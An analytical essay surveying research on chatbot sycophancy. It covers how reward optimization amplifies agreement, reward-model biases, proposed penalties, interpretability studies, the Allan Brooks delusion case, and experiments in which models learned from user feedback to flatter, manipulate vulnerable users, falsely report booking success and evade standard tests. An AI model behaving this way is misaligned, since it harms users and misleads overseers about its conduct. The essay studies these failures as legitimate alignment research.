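A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the base model's agreeing replies tend to have the larger weights exp(βr). The theorem holds for any feature of a reply, so it also applies to the exclamation marks and misplaced goodbyes that Meta got by training on hearts.

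The covariance becomes simpler when each reply either agrees or corrects. Let a be the share of the base model's replies that agree, m₁ the average weight exp(βr) among those replies, and m₀ the average weight among the corrections. Then

change in agreement = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a larger average weight than correcting ones. The factor a(1 − a) is largest when the base model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always corrects the user. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the two average weights.

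In an invented example, every reply that agrees with a false claim earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of exp(β), with these results:

| How often the base model agrees | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 40% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |

The first row could describe a question the model is unsure about, and the second a fact it knows well. Shapira and colleagues remark that a confident base model effectively eliminates the amplification, because a(1 − a) is then almost zero, but this holds only under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, the difference between the weights grows exponentially and outweighs the small factor, so knowledge delays the change without preventing it. The well-informed model agrees half the time once β reaches about 6.9,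 and a model ten times less prone to agree would do so at about 9.2.

The raters' bias doesn't have to be large either, because only the product of β and the reward gap matters in this example. If raters chose agreement just 55% of the time, the reward gap would be 0.2, and β = 5 would raise agreement from 20% to 40%. A gap of 1 produces the same increase at β = 1.

These figures describe an ideal case with unlimited ratings, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that finds the exact optimum for every prompt. The example also assumes that all replies of one kind earn the same reward. Actual training takes a limited number of steps and learns from samples. If it draws eight replies per prompt, a model that agrees once in a thousand replies will produce an agreeing reply for fewer than 1% of prompts, so training may seldom find the reward for agreeing. This could protect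 a well-informed model. But one network answers all prompts, and a habit of agreeing that it learns on uncertain questions could spread to questions it knows the answers to. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, so nobody outside a company can say which column of the table describes its chatbot.

Rare replies matter more as pressure grows. When β is small, the change in agreement is approximately β × Cov(A, r), so its direction depends only on which kind of reply earns more on average. When β is large, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome, and the paper includes a counterexample in which the direction reverses. In an invented example, agreement still earns 1 and corrections earn 0, except for one correction in a hundred, which earns 3. A base model that agrees 20% of the time then agrees 36% of the time at β = 1 but only 6% at β = 3. The reverse is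 also possible. If a few flattering replies earn very high rewards, strong pressure can increase agreement even though corrections earn more on average.

Chai's filter instead picked the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. For this procedure, called best-of-N after the number of candidates, Shapira and colleagues derive a result that does not depend on idealized training:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, Uᴺ⁻¹)

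U is the share of the base model's replies whose reward is no higher than a given reply's. That reply is selected from a set of N only if it outscores the other N − 1, which happens with probability Uᴺ⁻¹. Selection therefore makes agreement more common when agreeing replies are concentrated near the top of the reward ranking, and a larger N gives more weight to the very top.

Suppose a system generates several replies and picks the highest-ranked one, and every agreeing reply outranks every correction. A model that agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its replies would then agree 59% of the time when the system picks from four candidates, and 97% when it picks from sixteen. If the model agreed in only 0.1% of its replies because it knew the correct answer, the figures would be 0.4% and 1.6%. Knowledge therefore protects much better against selection from a small number of candidates than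 against strong training.

### How often reward models favor agreement

Whether agreement increases depends on how real reward models score it. Shapira and colleagues took questions from a test built by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they instructed language models to write 64 replies supporting the user and 64 correcting the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

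On most prompts, then, truthful replies earned more reward, and the theory predicts that optimizing on those prompts makes a chatbot less sycophantic. To check this, the team sorted the prompts by which kind of reply earned more reward and applied best-of-N to a different model. As N grew, that model agreed more often on prompts where agreement earned more and less often on the others. This pattern would explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with the Claude 2 preference model. The tested model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

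The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The instructions to support the user probably also made replies more encouraging in style, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of content. Some prompts are also odd examples of a false belief, such as one in which the user suggests that the chatbot's favorite color is blue. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies, so the experiment confirms how optimization uses a reward gap but doesn't show that human raters caused the gap.

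The reward models were also small and fairly old, but newer ones have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking at the time, and found that sycophancy persisted. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty.

### A penalty for agreement

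If the trouble comes from the extra reward that agreement earns, a developer could subtract that extra reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that keeps training from making a chatbot more sycophantic than its base model. On prompts that convey a false belief, the corrected reward is

r − λA, with λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

The penalty λ is zero if training would not have increased agreement anyway. In the invented example it equals 1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement, so a model that agreed 20% of the time still does at any β. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply, so it doesn't change how agreeing replies rank against each other or how corrections do. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet the condition, this one is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. The aim is to keep the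 other benefits of training on human preferences.

Even with the proof, the penalty is hard to apply. A developer needs a detector that recognizes agreement, even when it is conveyed by tone or omission, and must also know which users are wrong. That may be feasible for questions of fact, but there is no reference answer for a business idea or a quarrel with a spouse. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards replies that agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single λ for all of them, which keeps agreement steady on average but allows it to rise on some prompts.

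They did not test the penalty in training. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward. Fein and colleagues had less success with a related method, which finds a single direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias and removes it. This worked for biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers, but did not work well for sycophancy. The two results are compatible because a signal can be good enough to detect agreement even if removing it doesn't remove everything that makes agreement score well.

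Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. Developers had curated the training data of several newer reward models to stop them from favoring long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Too strong a penalty for agreement could similarly produce a chatbot that contradicts users who are right.

### Preference data, written values and user profiles

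The theory does not specify how biased raters are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured this bias and found it weaker and less consistent than the simple story implies. The study counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI grader judges how well founded each claim is and places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgments on 92 to 93% of test items.

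The team applied it to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, paid workers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, contains votes from its visitors. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries. The figures below give the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last row gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement alone.

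| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases in which the user is right, where raters should reward it. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly preferred replies that validated invalid moral or interpersonal claims. These voters rate replies to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they do so. But the three collections differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the result. Two other AI graders agreed only moderately with the main one on individual replies but found the same overall direction.

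A bias of two percentage points could still grow under optimization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that raters who properly reward agreement with valid claims may teach a reward model to score agreement highly in general. But the researchers did not train a model on these choices, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy the data would produce.

Rewards can also come from a language model, instead of human raters, that judges replies against written criteria. The study's second experiment tested what happens when those criteria express an admirable value. The team searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude then wrote criteria for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious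 corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second set of criteria for each value emphasized its opposite. The team trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set, and one more copy with a neutral judge.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites and 37.9% for the neutral one. The gap between values and opposites grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to almost 3 points at the end, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The effect is modest, given that the researchers picked the values to produce it and that the opposing criteria often explicitly required the judge to reward correction. Most of the sycophancy did not come from the chosen values, since even the neutral model agreed inappropriately with more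 than a third of the messages, which the researchers had designed to invite agreement.

The team then repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Training for some of them, such as self-expression and context-awareness, produced more inappropriate agreement than training for their opposites. Training for others, including realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity and clinical precision, produced less. We would expect both results from the covariance theorem, which applies to any reward. Agreeing replies become more common when the criteria score them higher, and rarer when the criteria score corrections higher. A company can therefore partly control sycophancy through the criteria it writes, but a well-meant word such as "supportive" can increase it.

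The largest effect in the study came from giving models information about the user, which required no training. Many chatbots now receive a profile of the user or a record of past conversations with each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, a one-paragraph profile that matched the invented person behind the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The matching profile had a smaller effect when such a conversation came between it and the user's message.

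Giving these models a profile of the user thus made them more likely to say what the user wanted to hear, but the models varied widely. The profile added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. This spread suggests that developers can largely prevent this kind of sycophancy, at least in single replies to synthetic users.

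### Warmth without approval ratings

Developers can also make a chatbot more sycophantic without optimizing for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), stresses that this method involves no explicit feedback or preference optimization.

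The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly on average. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief.

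Further tests suggest that warmth was the cause. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and they performed about as well as the originals or better. Merely telling a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

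Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the connection from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other. If so, a company could remove every bias from its raters and still get a sycophantic chatbot by asking for a friendly one. The agreement penalty would not undo this either, because it only stops agreement from rising above the starting model's level. If the starting model is already warm and sycophantic, the penalty can leave it that way.

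## Does a chatbot know better when it flatters?

A chatbot that affirms a user's false belief may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer and flatter the user anyway. Hibbard expected machines that understood people to avoid harming them. His defense can hold only if the chatbot flatters because it lacks the correct answer. The fifth condition for wireheading users, that the system can tell they would not endorse their state, also depends on whether the chatbot has the correct answer.

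Knowing, in this sense, requires neither consciousness nor motives. A model knows something if it answers correctly when someone asks neutrally, or if researchers can read the answer from its internal activity. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a plan to open a café, and the plan's own figures imply a loss. A chatbot that praises the plan might still know any of four things:

1. the right answer, that the café would lose money
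2. the general norm, that an assistant should not praise a plan that will fail
3. what this user values, such as hearing bad news before she spends her savings
4. what will please this user, which is praise

A model can have some of this knowledge without the rest. It might recite the norm but misjudge what the user wants, or know which replies earn a thumbs-up but not why. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of facts against an answer key, but they have no such key for what a person values on reflection, which is the knowledge that matters most for endorsement.

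### The right answer

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ruled out ignorance by using only simple questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, such as what 18 − 12 is. They then added a user's claim about the answer. When the model repeated the claim, they counted the agreement as sycophantic if the claim was wrong and as genuine if it was right. They separately studied praise, such as telling users that their question is insightful.

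A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each representing the text as long lists of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. This difference defines a direction, and an example's position along it indicates whether the behavior is present. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, sycophantic and genuine agreement looked almost identical. Between layers 20 and 30, the direction for sycophantic agreement ranked sycophantic examples above others more than 97% of the time. The model's internal representations therefore distinguish false claims from true ones even when its reply repeats the claim.

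Praise had its own direction in the model's activity, nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement. Pushing the activity along one of the three directions changed the matching behavior and left the other two nearly unchanged. Training that stops a chatbot from endorsing false claims may therefore not reduce its lavish praise.

Without such interference, however, the model almost never agreed with a wrong claim about facts this easy, so the main experiment is weaker evidence about models that give in on their own. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied models that do. One of them, Google's small Gemma-2-2B, agreed with users' wrong beliefs 28% of the time. Pandey examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in twelve open models from five companies. He ranked each model's heads by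 how strongly they responded to the difference between true and false statements, and again by how strongly they responded to the difference between a user's right and wrong opinions. In the median model, two-thirds of the top heads appeared in both rankings, when chance would produce an overlap of about one head.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model now agreed with wrong beliefs 81% of the time, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to carry a signal that a belief is wrong, which often stops the model from agreeing. When Meta updated the later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its earlier level and the shared heads remained. This suggests that the model already had the signal and the update changed how the model used it.

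Pandey concludes that these models detect the error and agree anyway. But the main comparison averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, including those where the model disagreed, so it does not show that the signal was present every time the model agreed. The finding also concerns factual errors. On contested opinions, the same heads were active but carried a different signal, so the finding does not show that a model praising a bad poem has detected that the poem is bad.

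*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes similar results from Wang and colleagues. In their experiments, when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, and late layers overrode learned facts. Some changes of answer have a more innocent explanation, which is that the model is unsure and so has some reason to consider the user's view. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats conformity as a function of this uncertainty. A single correct answer could also be a lucky guess. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduces that risk by keeping only multiple-choice questions that a model still answers correctly when the options are reordered. Models still switched to wrong answers on some of these questions when users stated wrong opinions.

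### The norm against flattery

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT and Claude, when asked, readily agree that they should not drive people towards psychosis and can describe how to avoid it. The essay compares them to a man called John, who agrees that flattering a friend on the verge of psychosis is dangerous but often does it anyway. John's agreement gives no assurance that he will treat the next friend any better.

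A model can also state the norm without accurately predicting how often it breaks it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six labs to predict their own behavior in nine tests. The sycophancy test measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Accurate predictions would be higher for the subjects in which the model gave in more. Across the nine tests, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior averaged 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For sycophancy it was 0.03, because models mostly predicted that they would not give in at all. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

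Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation for sycophancy to 0.37. But asking about "capable AI agents" in general gave 0.43, and using the measured behavior of other models instead of predictions gave 0.67. The self-descriptions are thus generic, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that they reflect a picture of AI assistants that models learned from text. The answers did differ in one way, as estimates of harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower when models were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and a third leading model were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models.

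*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) compares self-descriptions with conduct more loosely. The researchers had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits, such as cruel and kind, and compared the results with developers' documents and known failures. They conclude that sycophancy complicates the models' claims to kindness. This contradiction is weaker than a failed prediction, because many people would call a flattering reply kind. The researchers' more useful point is that the same training produces both the self-ratings and the behavior, so the ratings are not a neutral report on the behavior.

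Models can nevertheless act on the norm when told to. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a task that psychologists designed to study politeness. A person has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The model learns the expert's true opinion as a number of stars and must choose among eight remarks, such as calling the cake "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to informing the listener and to making the listener feel good.

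When told to be informative or to be kind, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models gave more weight to that goal, and they shifted more than people do when given the same instructions. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to informing. These models could therefore give a candid reply. But the task supplied the true opinion, so it didn't test whether they would form an honest judgment themselves.

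### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered an enormously powerful mathematical formula. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT encouraged the belief and convinced him that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger (Fortune, 2025). He later gave the full conversation to the New York Times. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the newspaper's investigation.

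Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT's claims partly because he asked Google's Gemini about them. Gemini had not been part of the long conversation, and it quickly identified the claims as groundless. The If Anyone Builds It essay adds that the Times journalists later tested Gemini and found that it could slip into the same behavior as ChatGPT.

The contrast between the two chatbots proves little by itself, because different companies trained them. The journalists' test is stronger evidence, because the same chatbot both rejected the delusion and went along with one. It was therefore able to recognize such a claim as absurd. But conversation length wasn't the only difference between the situations. Brooks had asked Gemini to judge claims it hadn't made, whereas a chatbot deep in a conversation would have to judge its own.

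In a study that 404 Media covered in April 2026, researchers in New York and London simulated a delusional user and tested the persona on five chatbots, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5. The risk of sliding into shared delusion differed among the chatbots, so it is not an unavoidable property of language models.

### What chatbots assume that users want

Flattery may also come from a mistaken idea of the user. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind a message. For questions about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of responses. The team also had models score nine assumptions about the user. The higher a model scored the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, the more validation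 its reply tended to give (rank correlation 0.62).

To test whether the assumptions affect the replies, Cheng and colleagues located directions that represent them inside two Llama models. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants support or validation made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The method had little effect on sycophancy about facts, which fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that different kinds of sycophancy have different internal causes.

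The researchers then asked people what kind of response they would expect. Some judged posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Participants said the writer wanted reassurance or empathy in 68% of answers when they treated a post as a message to other people, and in 54% when they imagined putting the question to an AI. For messages that hinted at a wish for validation, the figures were 94% and 58%. Cheng and colleagues infer that models trained on human conversation overestimate how much comfort people want from a machine.

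If so, some flattery is the kind of mistake that Hibbard thought better understanding would cure. But the evidence for a mistake is limited. Participants imagined themselves asking the AI, but in the other condition they judged a stranger's wishes, which could account for part of the difference. More than half of the answers favored comfort even from an AI. When *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the measurement on 300 advice questions, the link between validation and an assumed need for support was weaker, with a correlation of 0.31. The link vanished in one of four altered versions of the model.

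What people expect from a reply may also differ from what they value on reflection. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, because its participants had written down how they wanted AI to behave. About 1,500 people did this in 2023 and also rated chatbots' replies. The team trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings and another that could also adapt to each person. Two years later, 530 participants returned and talked with both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked with two models that had not been trained on the ratings, one of which received a profile of the user in its prompt.

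On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model that learned from everyone about 4 points above the original, and the personalized one about 6 points above. So most of the benefit came from learning what pleases people in general. Both trained models also became more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people favored sycophantic replies even after the researchers controlled for reply length.

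The model with a profile scored almost 4 points below the original, and its shorter replies explain much of the gap. Some of the profiles summarized the person's own account of what they wanted, and 92% of participants agreed that their statement from 2023 still reflected them. Even so, these accounts did little to help the model please them.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn if users approved of harmful replies. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the team trained the model towards the approved replies and away from the others, then repeated the process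 with the updated model. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges and covered four settings.

| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use, violence or theft | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | A ticket, though a hidden error blocks the booking | Claim success, or raise doubts about making the trip |
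| Action advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | An answer on a contested topic | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the model had rarely given them at the start except in some of the action advice. The mathematics of amplification does not determine whether training will sample rare replies often enough to reward them, but in this case training did. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior.

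In the next therapy-talk experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with background implying either that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted vulnerable users when the background did not describe them as gullible, so it could exploit other clues that predicted approval.

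This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn what will please a particular user. It doesn't show that the model knew what that user valued, because a learned rule linking a clue to a reply could produce the same behavior. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem because the behavior was targeted. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

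Williams and colleagues next had a trained model write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful behavior. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). In rare cases the model wrote down an openly harmful aim without appealing to the user's well-being.

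Motivated reasoning in the scratchpad makes it harder to claim that a flattering model knows better. If the scratchpad shows how the model reached its reply, training had changed the model's judgment about what was good for vulnerable users as well as how it treated them. If the scratchpad only justifies the reply, the model may still have had its original judgment, but that judgment affected neither the scratchpad nor the reply. This analysis cannot settle which explanation is right, because it rests on selected examples and earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reaches its answer.

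Attempts to prevent the behavior only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to persuade users not to book instead.

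These results all depend on simulated users whom the researchers instructed to reward certain replies. The researchers concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic, because a user who takes the harmful action always has a good experience and rates the chatbot more highly. They defend the results by arguing that a small share of such users is enough to produce the effect. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became too unstable to show whether longer contact would make manipulation worse.

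Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, which gives some idea of how far to trust simulated users. Its average ranking of the four models closely matched the human one, and it rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did. But when it read a participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favorite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their stated favorite 69% of the time. Simulations thus seem fairly reliable about the direction of people's average bias, but they are much less reliable about the individual differences that the targeting result depends on. Real vulnerable users may give less obvious clues than the ones in these experiments, although a large company would also have far more conversations in which to find them.

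### Values and irrationalities in a recommender

Knowledge of what moves people can be more dangerous than knowledge of what they value. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make this argument with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and earns a reward whenever the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

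P(finish) = exp(−d² − e²)

Here d is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and e is its distance from the user's irrationalities. The user benefits only from the match with their preferences, so the value of watching is 10 − 100d². A value of zero means the video is worth as much as whatever else the user would have done with the time.

In an invented example, a recommender chooses between two videos. The first suits the user well but has few tricks (d² = 0.02, e² = 0.5). The user would finish it 59% of the time and gain 8 points of value. The second suits the user less but has the right tricks (d² = 0.15, e² = 0.05). The user would finish it 82% of the time and lose 5 points. A recommender that maximizes finished videos picks the second.

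Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users. A recommender that knew both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them 2.4 points worse off on average. One that always chose the video the user would like best got only 46% finished, but left users about 3 points better off. Two other recommenders started with one kind of knowledge and learned the other by observation. They were equally good at getting videos finished, but the one that started with only irrationalities did users the most harm at first. The one that started with only preferences did less harm at first, but more as it learned which tricks worked.

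The ranking follows largely from the assumptions, since both kinds of feature make people watch but only one benefits them. Whether users end up above or below zero depends on the numbers 10 and 100, which the researchers chose. The model is still a clear example of the gap between knowing what people value and optimizing for it, because the recommender with complete knowledge of people's values served them badly throughout.

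Williams and colleagues' chatbot resembles the recommender that starts with knowledge of users' irrationalities. It learned from thumbs-up ratings which users would reward encouragement, but the ratings contained no information about what those users would later wish it had told them. Gorman and Armstrong recommend teaching a system human values directly, because many combinations of values and irrationalities would produce the same choices, so behavior alone cannot reveal which values people hold.

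### Complacency

The word "know" may credit chatbots with too much. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, and a language model has no advantage to gain. They prefer to call models complacent, meaning they tend to go along with what users write because training data, reward signals and product design favor agreement over correction. In their account, developers can still be sycophantic, for instance by keeping users comfortable to increase retention.

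Even if the part of the argument about motives is true, it changes little here. Sycophancy is a property of replies and requires no intention. The gap between what a system knows and what it optimizes doesn't require intention either, since Gorman and Armstrong's recommender shows this gap without having any motives.

Germani and Spitale also make the stronger claim that models have almost no internal pressure to examine what users say unless prompted to. The evidence on simple facts counts against this. Gemma-2-2B became far more agreeable when Pandey silenced a few attention heads, so those heads must have been limiting its agreement to some extent. Complacency also poorly describes the behavior of the booking assistant, which told users something false that they had not claimed, or steered them away from a trip they wanted.

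Complacency fits other cases better. A model that assumes users want reassurance, as Cheng and colleagues found, may never check whether a plan is any good. Complacency may be the right explanation for everyday advice, where researchers have found no separate signal of error. Germani and Spitale propose measuring it by how often a model accepts a false premise, corrects an error unasked, or changes its answer when a user rephrases the question. These measures would show how complacently a model behaves, but they might not distinguish a model that registers every error and suppresses it from one that never checks for errors.

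### Losing track in long conversations

Another possibility is that a model knows better at the start of a conversation but no longer does by the time it causes harm. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, commented on the Brooks case that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that what they are saying has become absurd (summarized in Longreads, 2025).

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a change of this kind inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal activity to tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. To keep the classifier from just tracking the answer the model was about to give, they included prompts in which a user declares "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. They then gave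 the model prewritten conversations, including one in which the chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

As the conversation went on, the model's internal signal reversed for questions about the subject being discussed, so that it marked false answers as true. The signal for answers about basic science stayed roughly the same. If the same thing happens while a user and a chatbot elaborate a grand theory, the model may no longer have any internal signal that the theory is wrong, and so nothing to override when it agrees. This also limits what Pandey's method can show about long conversations, since a signal that means "false" early on may mean something else later.

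Lampinen and colleagues offer another interpretation, that the model is playing a role the conversation suggests. On this view, the reversed signal might mean "true for the character" while the model's ordinary knowledge remains available. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

One experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the view that a chatbot can know better when it flatters. The researchers measured how far a model's internal activity had moved from its usual assistant persona. In a conversation with Qwen 3 32B, a user became convinced that they had a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that relatives were worried. The model, which had drifted far from the persona by then, assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. When the researchers reran the conversation while limiting the drift, the model nudged the user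 towards healthier behavior. They had given it no new information about delusions, so it already had what it needed to give the better reply.

Long conversations may also change what a model assumes about the user. Cheng and colleagues had models read eight real transcripts, each more than 500 exchanges long, from six people who had suffered severe harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the user wanted, for example, emotional support and company. Llama 70B's scores for these assumptions fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also cites research in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

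Losing track is a plausible explanation for cases like Brooks's, but not for sycophancy in general. It can't explain flattery in a first reply, and Williams and colleagues' models learned their harmful behavior in conversations of one or two exchanges.

### Telling the explanations apart

A direct test would stop a conversation just after the chatbot flatters the user and question the model in several ways. Nobody appears to have run all of these checks on the same replies. The explanations predict different results:

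| Explanation | Judges the transcript in a new conversation | Judges its reply in the same conversation | Checks the user's claim before replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows and flatters anyway | Sees the problem | Sees the problem | Still flatters |
| It is complacent | Sees the problem | Sees the problem | Stops flattering |
| It has lost track | Sees the problem | Misses it | Misses the error |
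| It never knew | Misses it | Misses it | Misses the error |

The new conversation should present the transcript as another chatbot's work, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves too favorably. A model that fails to see the problem in the original conversation might be defending its earlier reply instead of having lost track, as the scratchpad reasoning suggests. Researchers would also need to read its internal activity at that moment, using a classifier they had checked against known facts at the same point in the conversation. For claims about Pandey's signal, they should look only at the replies where the model gave in.

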